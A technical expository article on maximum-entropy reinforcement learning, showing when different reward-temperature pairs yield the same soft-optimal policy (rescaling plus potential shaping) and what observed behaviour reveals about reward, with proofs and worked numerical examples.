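# When different rewards and temperatures produce the same maximum-entropy policy, and what behaviour reveals about reward

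## Maximum-entropy policies and the temperature

In machine learning, reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, and economists use the same mathematics to describe people. In the maximum-entropy version, the agent also receives a bonus for acting unpredictably. A positive number called the temperature sets the weight of this bonus. The agent therefore chooses among several actions, taking better ones more often, whereas an ordinary reward-maximiser would settle on a single best action.

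An observer sees the agent's actions but not its reward or temperature. Different rewards at different temperatures can produce exactly the same policy, which limits what the observer can learn about the agent's reward.

### The decision problem

A Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time, consists of a finite set of states s, a finite set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a reward R(s,a) and a discount factor γ. P(s'|s,a) is the chance that state s' follows when the agent takes action a in state s. The discount factor is at least 0 and below 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. If the reward also depends on the next state, R(s,a) stands for its average over the possible next states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that this averaging loses no generality as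 long as the environment stays fixed.

A policy π assigns to each state a probability π(a|s) for every action. Its entropy in state s measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy here uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, when all actions are equally likely. With two actions, the maximum is log 2, about 0.69.

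The maximum-entropy agent chooses π to maximise

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

where α > 0 is the temperature. The symbol comes from Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, who used this objective to train simulated swimming and walking robots; other authors write λ, σ or τ for the same quantity. The policy that attains the maximum is the soft-optimal policy.

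The entropy in this objective is the entropy of the agent's choices, summed state by state. The entropy of trajectories also includes the environment's randomness, so the two differ unless the environment is deterministic. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an agent rewarded for trajectory entropy would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

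### Deriving the soft-optimal policy

Start with a single choice. Each action a has a value x(a), and the agent picks probabilities m(a) to maximise Σ m(a) x(a) + αH(m). Define

Z = Σ_a exp(x(a)/α) and p(a) = exp(x(a)/α) / Z

so that x(a) = α log p(a) + α log Z. Substituting this for x(a) turns the agent's objective into

α log Z − α Σ_a m(a) log( m(a)/p(a) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between m and p, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when m equals p. Therefore p is the unique best choice, and it gives the agent a total of α log Z. The rule that makes probabilities proportional to exp(x(a)/α) is called softmax.

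In a sequential problem the value of an action includes what comes after it. Let V(s), the soft value, be the best attainable total of reward and entropy bonus from state s onward. Let Q(s,a), the soft Q-function, be the best attainable total once the agent has committed itself to a as its first action. Committing to a earns R(s,a) now and leaves the agent in some next state, from which it can do no better than V(s'):

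Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

The expectation runs over the next state. In state s the agent faces the single choice just solved, with Q(s,a) in the place of x(a):

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α )

The first two of these formulas are the soft Bellman equations. They define Q in terms of V and V in terms of Q, and they have exactly one solution. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this for a temperature of 1, and the argument works for any other temperature. If two guesses at Q differ by at most d anywhere, the values V computed from them also differ by at most d, because the log-sum-exp formula never magnifies a difference. Discounting then shrinks the gap between the updated guesses to at most γd. Repeated updating therefore converges to the same solution from any starting guess, and after k rounds the error is at most γ^k times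 the original error.

Taking logarithms in the formula for the policy gives

α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Every later argument about what behaviour reveals uses this identity. The left side contains only the temperature and observable behaviour, while the right side, called the advantage in reinforcement learning, combines the reward with the value of everything that may follow. For two actions in the same state, V(s) cancels, so α times the log odds between them equals the difference in their Q-values. The identity also implies that the agent takes every action, however bad, with positive probability.

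A soft-optimal policy is easy to confuse with a Boltzmann-rational one, which applies the softmax to the ordinary Q-function and so leaves out the entropy bonus for later steps. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, with no reward for passing through either. Behind the left door are two actions, one with reward 0 and one with reward −10. Behind the right door are two actions that both have reward 0. All paths then lead to the same final state. The doors have equal ordinary Q-values because the best action behind each has reward 0, so a Boltzmann-rational policy picks each door half the time. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the soft-optimal policy takes the right door about 65 per cent of the time, because the agent can randomise there without losing reward. Haarnoja and colleagues stress that their agents seek out states where they will have high entropy later, rather than only randomising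 at the current step.

### What the temperature does

An agent chooses once between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 0. Under the softmax policy with temperature α, it chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/α)).

| Temperature α | Probability of A | Probability of B | Soft value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
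| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 7.44 |

As α approaches 0, the agent almost always takes the better action, and the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum. As α approaches infinity, both probabilities approach one half, and nearly all of the value comes from the entropy bonus. Only the ratio of the reward gap to the temperature enters the formula, so *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), like much of the field, sets the temperature to 1.

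Both limits carry over to sequential problems. The bonus can add at most α log|A| per step, where |A| is the number of actions, so the soft value exceeds the ordinary optimal value by at most α log|A|/(1 − γ), which goes to zero as α does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the uniform policy as the limit for very high temperatures. This holds if every state offers the same number of actions. If some states offer more than others, the limit is in general not uniform, because an agent that cares only about entropy prefers moves that lead to more options.

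### Two origins of the same rule

The machine-learning version began with work on imitation. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues modelled drivers' route choices from noisy records of real journeys. The model's routes had to match the drivers' on average in certain measured features. Many distributions over routes meet this requirement, and they chose the one with the highest entropy, on the principle that a model should assume no more than the data require.

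Their first version did not properly handle environments with random transitions. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) fixed this by conditioning each action only on what the agent could know at the time, and derived an undiscounted form of the soft recursion above. Replacing its log-sum-exp with an ordinary maximum recovers the classical algorithm for finding an optimal policy. The reward in their derivation is a weighted sum of the features, whose weights are the multipliers on the matching constraints. No temperature appears, which amounts to fixing α at 1. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy hovering demonstrations of 100 time steps each. A controller optimised for the recovered cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost.

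Economists had reached the same rule two decades earlier in a different way. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. In the class of models that grew out of this work, each action a brings the reward R(s,a) plus a random shock ε(a) in every period. The decision-maker sees the shocks and takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), without randomising. The choice looks random to the researcher, who knows s but not the shocks.

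Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, with scale α and mean zero. For some constant c, the probability that a single shock stays below x is then exp(−exp(−(x − c)/α)). The probability that every Q(s,a) + ε(a) stays below x is the product of such terms, one for each action, and the product simplifies to

exp( −exp(−(x − c)/α) · Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α) ) = exp( −exp(−(x − c − V(s))/α) )

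with V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α), exactly as before. The largest total therefore follows the same Gumbel curve, moved to the right by V(s), and its mean is V(s). A similar integral shows that action a comes out on top with probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), which is the softmax again. With γ = 0 the model reduces to the multinomial logit, a standard tool for one-off choices such as how to travel to work.

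The entropy bonus equals the decision-maker's expected gain from the shocks. When the decision-maker picks action a, the shock attached to a averages −α log π(a|s), which is larger for unattractive actions because they are chosen only when their shocks are large. Averaging over all choices gives the bonus, αH(π(·|s)).

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the two routes as completely different analyses that arrive at the same policy structure. Kang proves that, with matching scales, the two models give the same Q-function, the same policy and the same distribution of observed states and actions, so they cannot be distinguished from behaviour. They do imply different things about the agent. The economists Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own choices, and regard the bonus as a stand-in for circumstances the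 researcher cannot see. Gleave and Toyer treat it as a way to model a demonstrator's random mistakes. The extra αH is a benefit to the person if the shocks are real, but benefits no one if it represents mistakes. The choice between these readings affects a calculation of how well off people are, but not which rewards fit a given policy.

### From behaviour back to reward

So far we have derived the policy from the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses an agent's actions to infer the reward it was pursuing. Two separate problems make this difficult.

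One difficulty is statistical, because an observer must estimate the policy from a finite record. Cao and colleagues estimate π(a|s) as the share of visits to state s on which the agent took action a. This estimate converges to π(a|s) as the record grows, provided that the agent keeps returning to every state. In the choice between A and B at α = 1, where the true difference in value is 1, a hundred observations give an estimate of that difference with a standard error of about 0.23. Ten thousand observations reduce the error to 0.023. Estimation is harder at low temperatures. At α = 0.1 the agent takes action B about once in 22,000 choices, so an observer with a shorter record may never see it.

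The other difficulty is identifiability, which more data cannot resolve. Suppose the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor exactly. The reward is identified if only one reward is consistent with them. It is identified up to certain changes if the consistent rewards differ only by those changes. The simplest such change is adding a constant c to every reward. Every Q(s,a) and V(s) then rises by c/(1 − γ), so Q − V and the policy stay the same, and the observer cannot recover c. In sequential problems, the set of rewards that produce the same policy is much larger than this.

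An agent without an entropy bonus would reveal far less about its reward. Its choices show which action is best in each state, but not by how much, and a constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal. At a positive temperature, the odds of choosing one action over another also reflect how much better it is.

Someone who only wants to copy an agent in the environment where they observed it needs only its policy. The reward matters when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues trace this point to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when their conditions change, so a rule fitted to the old conditions predicts behaviour poorly under the new ones. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data offered no direct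 evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same people would do under other tax rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. A good fit to past purchases is not enough for such a forecast, because preferences that would produce the same purchases under the old tax could produce different ones under the new tax.

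## A single decision: rescaled reward plus a function of the state

Suppose that the agent cares only about the reward of its current action, so that γ = 0. The soft Q-function is then the reward itself, and the policy is a softmax over rewards:

π(a|s) = exp(R(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(R(s,b)/α)

Call a reward R together with the temperature α at which the agent pursues it a reward-temperature pair, and call two pairs equivalent if they have the same soft-optimal policy. With γ = 0, the pairs (R₁, α₁) and (R₂, α₂) are equivalent if and only if some function c of the state satisfies

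R₂(s,a) = (α₂/α₁) R₁(s,a) + c(s)

for every state s and action a. The reward has to grow in proportion to the temperature. Beyond that, each state may carry any bonus or penalty, provided that every action in the state receives the same amount.

### Proof

Assume first that the condition holds. Dividing it by α₂ gives

R₂(s,a)/α₂ = R₁(s,a)/α₁ + c(s)/α₂

In the softmax formula, the extra term multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(c(s)/α₂). This factor cancels, so the two policies are the same.

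For the other direction, assume that the two policies are the same. Under the softmax, the log odds between two actions a and b in state s are

log( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ) = (R(s,a) − R(s,b))/α

Equal policies have equal odds, so

(R₂(s,a) − R₂(s,b))/α₂ = (R₁(s,a) − R₁(s,b))/α₁

Now fix one action b in each state and solve for R₂(s,a):

R₂(s,a) = (α₂/α₁) R₁(s,a) + [ R₂(s,b) − (α₂/α₁) R₁(s,b) ]

The bracket does not depend on a. It is the function c(s), which completes the proof.

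Cao and colleagues prove a more general formula for all the rewards that produce a given policy at a known temperature. With γ = 0 it reduces to R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s), where v can be any function of the state and equals the agent's soft value. The constant in the theorem is therefore a difference of soft values, c(s) = V₂(s) − (α₂/α₁)V₁(s). Counting unknowns also shows that the policy leaves one number per state undetermined. A state with k actions has k rewards, but only k − 1 of the policy's probabilities are independent because they add up to 1.

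The formula also shows that any policy that gives every action positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. An observer who sees choices from only one fixed set of actions therefore cannot test whether the agent follows the softmax rule.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the fixed-temperature result to continuous states and actions, over a finite number of steps. With only one step, behaviour determines the reward up to an added function of the state and changes on a set of states and actions with probability zero. For example, a driver who picks a steering angle from a continuous range has probability zero of picking any exact angle, so changing the reward of one angle doesn't change the driver's behaviour.

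### An example and some near misses

In a state with two actions, A and B, an agent with rewards (2, 0) at temperature 1 and an agent with rewards (11, 5) at temperature 3 both choose A with probability 0.881. Multiplying the first agent's rewards by the temperature ratio, 3, and adding c = 5 gives the second agent's rewards.

| Rewards of A and B | Temperature | Gap ÷ temperature | Probability of A |
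|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.881 |
| (11, 5) | 3 | 2 | 0.881 |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 0.67 | 0.661 |
| (4, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.982 |
| (11, 5) | 1 | 6 | 0.998 |

The last three rows change the reward or the temperature without a matching change in the other. For instance, doubling the reward at the same temperature raises the probability of A from 0.881 to 0.982. The two temperatures determine the reward multiplier that keeps the policy the same, and if they are equal, that multiplier must be 1.

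The multiplier must also be the same in every state. Suppose there is a second state in which the first agent has rewards (1, 0) and so chooses A with probability 0.731. The second agent, at temperature 3, matches this with rewards (−1, −4), which are three times the first agent's rewards minus 4. The added constant can differ between states, here 5 in the first and −4 in the second, without changing the choice probabilities. But if the multiplier were 6 in the second state, the second agent's rewards would be (6, 0) and it would choose A with probability 0.881. The multiplier must be the same across states because the agent uses one temperature in all of them; this restriction would not apply to an agent whose temperature varied by state.

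An increasing but non-linear transformation of the rewards keeps the same best action but changes the probabilities. For example, squaring the rewards (2, 1, 0) of three actions gives (4, 1, 0). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. No change of temperature can restore the original probabilities. Under the original rewards, the log odds of the best action over the middle one equal the log odds of the middle one over the worst, but after squaring, the former are three times the latter at every temperature. An example with only two actions in a single state would not show this, because any increasing transformation of two numbers is also a rescaling plus a constant.

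### Comparison with expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for preferences among lotteries. An agent whose preferences satisfy them acts as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function u. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so ku + b describes the same preferences for any positive k and any constant b.

An observer can learn how an agent's utilities are spaced from its choices between lotteries. If the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, then u(B) = p u(A) + (1 − p) u(C). Utilities of (2, 1, 0) for A, B and C imply indifference at p = 1/2. Squaring them gives (4, 1, 0) and moves indifference to p = 1/4, so squaring changes the preferences of an expected-utility maximiser too. Doubling them to (4, 2, 0) keeps indifference at p = 1/2 and leaves preferences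 unchanged.

A soft-optimal agent reveals the relative spacing of its rewards through how often it takes each action, even if it never chooses between lotteries. At a fixed temperature, its behaviour also depends on the scale of the rewards. For example, doubling the rewards (2, 1, 0) at α = 1 raises the probability of the best action from 0.67 to 0.87. The difference between two actions' rewards is α times the log odds of choosing one over the other, so an observer who knows α can calculate it. Without α, the observer learns only the ratios between reward differences, which is also all that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility provides.

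The additive constants also differ. Preferences over lotteries allow only one b, since the agent compares all outcomes with one another. In a one-step problem the agent never chooses between states, so the reward in each state can have its own constant.

### Deriving the softmax from axioms

All of this assumes the softmax rule. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option has a positive value, and that a person chooses it with probability equal to its value divided by the total value of the available options. The softmax is Luce's rule with values exp(R/α). Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, note that two sets of Luce values produce the same choices exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other. Multiplying every value by k adds α log k to every reward, so this is the theorem above for one state at a fixed temperature.

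Luce's rule assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*), Pitis (2026) uses a version of this condition to derive both the softmax and the entropy bonus.

The bonus appears to conflict with expected-utility theory. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes. In the choice between rewards 1 and 0 at α = 1, that average is 0.73, but the soft value is 1.31. Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance events in the environment from the agent's own choices.

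The agent's preferences over lotteries of deterministic plans, in which all the randomness comes from the environment, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They are also consistent over time, so if two plans start with the same action, the agent prefers the one with the better continuation. Together these axioms yield a reward, a discount factor that may depend on the state and action, and the usual relation between the value of an action now and the values of the states that may follow. Pitis also assumes that this relation still holds when the agent will choose randomly in those later states.

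Two more axioms govern choice, and each has a part about the policy and a part about value:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and the probability of an action depends only on how much the value of the whole menu would fall without it.
- Monotonicity: the agent takes better actions more often, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

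Pitis proves that an agent with at least three actions satisfies all these conditions if and only if, for some α > 0, it follows the softmax policy and values each menu at α log Σ exp(Q/α). The axioms do not determine the value of α.

To derive the softmax, let ψ(d) be the odds of choosing one action over another whose value is lower by d. Suppose action b's value is d₁ lower than a's, and c's is d₂ lower than b's. The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(d/α).

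For the value part, let f(p) be the loss from removing an action that the agent takes with probability p. A menu's total value must not depend on the order in which its actions are added, so f(p) = −α log(1 − p). In the earlier choice between rewards 1 and 0, where α = 1, the agent takes the worse action with probability 0.27. Removing it lowers the menu's value from 1.31 to 1, and this loss of 0.31 equals −log(1 − 0.27). Adding up the losses gives the soft value, which includes the entropy bonus.

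The argument for ψ requires a third action, so with only two actions other rules remain possible. The probit, for example, replaces the Gumbel shocks of the economists' model with normally distributed ones. Probabilities of 0.731 and 0.881 correspond to reward gaps in the ratio 1 to 2 under the softmax and about 1 to 1.91 under the probit. *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) also shows that shocks other than Gumbel ones can reproduce Luce's rule for comparisons between pairs.

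Pitis acknowledges that the value half of IIA is a strong assumption and that much of the argument depends on it. The entropy bonus represents the value of being able to choose, and the axioms assume that choice has this value without justifying it. This objection does not apply to the one-step theorem, because when γ = 0 the value of a menu does not affect behaviour, and the policy halves of the two axioms are enough to derive the softmax.

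### Objections to independence of irrelevant alternatives

A critic would object to the policy half instead. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in 1960. Gul and colleagues present a version with a train and three buses that differ only in colour. A traveller who does not care about colour might choose the bus 60 per cent of the time when one bus and the train are available. When all three buses are available, the traveller might choose each bus 20 per cent of the time and the train 40 per cent.

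An observer who assumes the softmax cannot fit both menus with a single reward function. The choices between one bus and the train imply that a bus's reward is 0.41α higher than the train's, but the choices among all four options imply that each bus's reward is 0.69α lower.

Pitis raises the same problem for a language model choosing among eleven equally valuable responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax gives the paraphrases together 91 per cent of the probability and the one distinct response 9 per cent.

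Gul and colleagues replace Luce's rule with one in which the decision-maker first picks an attribute, such as travelling by bus, and then picks an option that has it. Their rule reproduces the traveller's choices when the bus attribute has a value of 3 and the train attribute a value of 2. Pitis points to the nested logit, an older model that groups similar actions and applies the softmax within each group. Both remedies require someone to decide which options are similar. Gul and colleagues argue that similarity depends on the decision-maker and has to be inferred from observed choices, since a traveller who cared about colour would not treat the buses as duplicates.

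People also violate independence when no option is a near-copy of another. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews experiments on a condition equivalent to independence. If people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Choices broke this rule in 25 per cent of triplets in a study of monetary gambles, 26 per cent in one of gambles for cigarettes, and 46 per cent in one where participants picked which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. Sampling error would produce some violations even in people who obeyed the rule, so these percentages overstate the true rate by an unknown amount.

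One of their examples shows how large the departures can be. For three gambles with about the same expected winnings, the preference rates were 0.59 for A over B and 0.72 for B over C. Log odds add up under the softmax, which therefore predicts a rate of about 0.79 for A over C. The observed rate was 0.51. (The experimenters had asked for strength of preference, and the review converted the answers into choice proportions.)

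Pitis replies that the axioms prescribe how to design an agent and do not describe how people choose. Independence helps a designer, who can add or remove actions without changing the odds between the others. Some artificial agents still violate it. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws a guess at each action's value from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest guess. Suppose it believes that A is worth 2 or 5 and B is worth 0 or 4, all with equal chances. It then picks A three times as often as B. If a third action worth exactly 3 becomes available, it picks A only twice as often as B.

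None of these objections affects the theorem for an agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, because such an agent follows the softmax by construction. They matter when inferring a person's reward, because the softmax is then an empirical assumption. To test it, an observer can add or remove other options and check whether the odds between two actions stay the same.

### Hard cases

In a state with one action, the agent takes that action with probability 1 whatever its reward. The theorem gives the same result, because setting c(s) = R₂(s,a) − (α₂/α₁)R₁(s,a) satisfies its condition for any two rewards. So in a one-step problem, behaviour reveals nothing about the reward in such a state.

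If all actions in each state have the same reward, the agent chooses uniformly at any temperature. Any other reward that produces this policy must also be equal across the actions in each state, but the two temperatures can be anything, because rescaling a constant gives another constant. If the rewards of two actions differ in even one state, the scale of the reward is again tied to the temperature.

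No finite reward gives an action probability zero. Since R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s), the reward must fall without limit as the probability approaches zero. A modeller can remove an unused action from the menu, which amounts to giving it a reward of minus infinity, and apply the theorem to the remaining actions. In *Extended Luce Rules*, Horan notes that real data almost always include options that nobody chooses, and studies generalisations of Luce's rule that allow zero probabilities.

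A finite record cannot show that a probability is exactly zero. Suppose an agent with two actions takes A in all of 300 independent choices. If the probability of B were 1 per cent, this record would occur about 5 per cent of the time, so the observer can be fairly confident that B's probability is lower. A's reward then exceeds B's by at least about 4.6α, but the record sets no upper limit on the gap.

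## Sequential decisions: the general condition

Giving every action in a state the same bonus does not change behaviour in a one-step problem, but it usually does in a sequential one, because the agent's actions influence which states it reaches next and therefore which bonuses it collects. The condition for equivalence is therefore stricter in sequential problems.

Take an environment with fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor γ. The pairs (R₁, α₁) and (R₂, α₂) are equivalent if and only if some function h of the state satisfies

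R₂(s,a) = (α₂/α₁) R₁(s,a) + h(s) − γE[h(s')|s,a]

for every state s and action a, where the expectation runs over the next state s'. The reward still has to grow in proportion to the temperature. The bonus h(s), however, now comes with a charge: each action loses γ times the average of h over the states it may lead to. If γ = 0, the charge disappears and the one-step theorem returns.

Researchers call the addition of h(s) − γE[h(s')|s,a] to a reward potential shaping, and they call h the potential.

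### Why potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a corridor leads into a room that the agent always leaves after one step. One agent receives 9 for entering the room. Another receives 10 one step later, whatever it does in the room. Both rewards are worth 9 on entry, so the two agents behave alike, and someone who watches only their actions cannot tell when the reward arrives. The potential that turns the first reward into the second is 10 in the room and 0 elsewhere. It adds 10 to every action in the room and subtracts 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the step that leads there.

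The same cancellation happens along any path. Adding up the discounted shaping terms gives

Σ_t γ^t ( h(s_t) − γh(s_{t+1}) ) = h(s_0)

because each later value of h appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Shaping therefore adds h(s_0) to the agent's total whatever it does. If R₂ and R₁ satisfy the condition above, the second agent's objective is α₂/α₁ times the first agent's objective plus h(s_0), for every policy. The same policy maximises both, which already proves the "if" half of the theorem.

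*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a converse for problems with a fixed number of steps. If a reward's expected total from each state onward is the same under every policy, that reward must be a potential shaping term. Potential shaping terms are therefore exactly the rewards whose expected total from each state onward does not depend on the agent's policy.

### Proof

Dividing the objective by α gives

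E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t)/α + H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

Since α is positive, the same policy maximises this expression and the original one. The pair (R, α) is therefore equivalent to (R/α, 1), so the question becomes when R₁/α₁ and R₂/α₂ produce the same policy at temperature 1.

A theorem by Cao and colleagues answers it. Let π be any policy that gives every action positive probability, and let v be any function of the state. Then exactly one reward makes π the soft-optimal policy at temperature α and v the soft value:

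R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a]

Letting v range over all functions of the state gives every reward that could have produced π.

No other rewards are possible, because α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) for any soft-optimal policy. Replacing Q(s,a) with R(s,a) + γE[V(s')|s,a] and solving for R gives the formula, with the agent's soft value V in place of v.

It remains to show that every v works. Choose any v, define R by the formula, and let V be the soft value of an agent with this reward. V might in principle differ from v. Substituting R into the soft Bellman equations gives

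V(s) = v(s) + α log Σ_a π(a|s) exp( γE[V(s') − v(s')|s,a] / α )

Write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/α for the discrepancy. The equation becomes

exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp( γE[g(s')|s,a] )

Cao and colleagues now use Jensen's inequality, by which the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average exponent. Let m be the smallest value of g, and look at a state where g equals m. By Jensen's inequality, the right side is at least exp(γ × an average of values of g). No average of g can be below m, so

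exp(m) ≥ exp(γm)

This means that m ≥ γm, and since γ is below 1, m cannot be negative.

Let M be the largest value of g, attained at some state s. Jensen's inequality also shows that exp(γE[g(s')|s,a]) is at most the average of exp(γg(s')), which is at most exp(γM). Hence M ≤ γM, so M cannot be positive. The discrepancy is therefore zero in every state, so V = v. The soft Q-function is then α log π(a|s) + v(s), which gives the policy π.

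Jensen's inequality is convenient here but not essential. The exponent γE[g(s')|s,a] always lies between γm and γM, which gives both bounds directly.

To finish the proof of the general theorem, suppose that (R₁, α₁) and (R₂, α₂) have the same policy π, and let V₁ and V₂ be their soft values. Dividing each reward by its temperature gives

R₁/α₁ = log π(a|s) + V₁(s)/α₁ − γE[V₁(s')/α₁ | s,a]

R₂/α₂ = log π(a|s) + V₂(s)/α₂ − γE[V₂(s')/α₂ | s,a]

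Subtracting the upper line from the lower removes log π. Multiplying what is left by α₂ yields the condition of the theorem, with

h(s) = V₂(s) − (α₂/α₁)V₁(s)

The potential is therefore the difference between the two agents' soft values after rescaling.

### How much freedom remains

As in a one-step problem, the policy leaves one number per state undetermined. Cao and colleagues identify these numbers with the soft value v at each state. The policy alone does not restrict v, but for a known temperature, the policy and v together determine the reward.

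Different potentials always give different rewards. If two potentials gave the same shaping term, their difference d would satisfy d(s) = γE[d(s')|s,a]. The largest absolute value of d would then be at most γ times itself, so it must be zero.

We can use this condition to test whether two pairs are equivalent. We compute D(s,a) = R₂(s,a) − (α₂/α₁)R₁(s,a) and pick one action in each state. For those actions, the equations h(s) − γE[h(s')|s,a] = D(s,a) have exactly one solution h. The pairs are equivalent if h also satisfies the equations for all the other actions.

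### The condition for soft Q-functions

For soft Q-functions, the condition looks just like the one-step theorem. Two pairs are equivalent if and only if some function h of the state satisfies

Q₂(s,a) = (α₂/α₁) Q₁(s,a) + h(s)

This holds because the agent makes a single choice in each state, with Q in place of the reward. The function h is the same potential as before, since Q₂ = α₂ log π + V₂ and Q₁ = α₁ log π + V₁.

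The charge appears only on the way from Q back to R. The reward is what remains of Q after subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')|s,a]

Raising Q by h(s) in every state also raises V by h(s), so the reward changes by h(s) − γE[h(s')|s,a].

### An example with two states

Consider an environment with states A and B. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other state, and both actions always succeed. Let γ = 0.5 and α = 1. The agent stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B.

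An observer who sets v = 0 in both states obtains the logarithms of these probabilities as rewards. An observer who sets v(A) = 2 and v(B) = 0 adds 2 to both rewards in A and subtracts 0.5 × 2 = 1 from the reward for each action that leads to A. Tripling either set of rewards gives a set that produces the same policy at a temperature of 3.

| Rewards | Temperature | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
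|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 1 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| v(A) = 2, v(B) = 0 | 1 | 0.777 | 0.391 | −0.693 | −1.693 |
| v = 0, tripled | 3 | −0.669 | −4.828 | −2.079 | −2.079 |
| v(A) = 2, v(B) = 0, tripled | 3 | 2.331 | 1.172 | −2.079 | −5.079 |

All four rows produce the same policy. The soft Bellman equations confirm this for the rewards with v(A) = 2:

| State and action | Reward | γ × next soft value | Soft Q | Soft value of the state | Probability |
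|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.777 | 1 | 1.777 | 2 | 0.8 |
| A, switch | 0.391 | 0 | 0.391 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B, stay | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, switch | −1.693 | 1 | −0.693 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two rewards at temperature 1 explain the same behaviour differently. With v = 0, the agent in B is indifferent because both actions give the same immediate reward and nothing later depends on the choice. With v(A) = 2, switching gives 1 less immediate reward than staying, but it takes the agent to a state that is worth 1 after discounting.

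The action that the agent usually avoids can have the higher immediate reward. With v(A) = 4 and v(B) = 0, staying in A gives a reward of 1.777 and switching gives 2.391, yet the agent stays 80 per cent of the time. These explanations predict the same behaviour in this environment but can predict different behaviour in another.

### The bare-bonus error

In sequential problems, adding a function of the state to the soft Q-function leaves the policy unchanged, but adding one to the reward usually changes the policy, so the one-step condition does not generally carry over to rewards.

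Adding 1 to both rewards in A in the v = 0 row changes the policy, even though the reward gap between the two actions in A stays the same, because A becomes more attractive. Solving the soft Bellman equations again gives V(A) = 1.82 and V(B) = 0.66. In each state, half the difference between these values, 0.58, is added to the log odds of the action that leads to A. The agent now stays in A with probability 0.877, up from 0.8, and stays in B with probability 0.359, down from 0.5.

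| Change to the v = 0 rewards | Probability of staying in A | Probability of staying in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Add 1 to both rewards in A | 0.877 | 0.359 |
| Add 1 to all four rewards | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Shape with h(A) = 2, h(B) = 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

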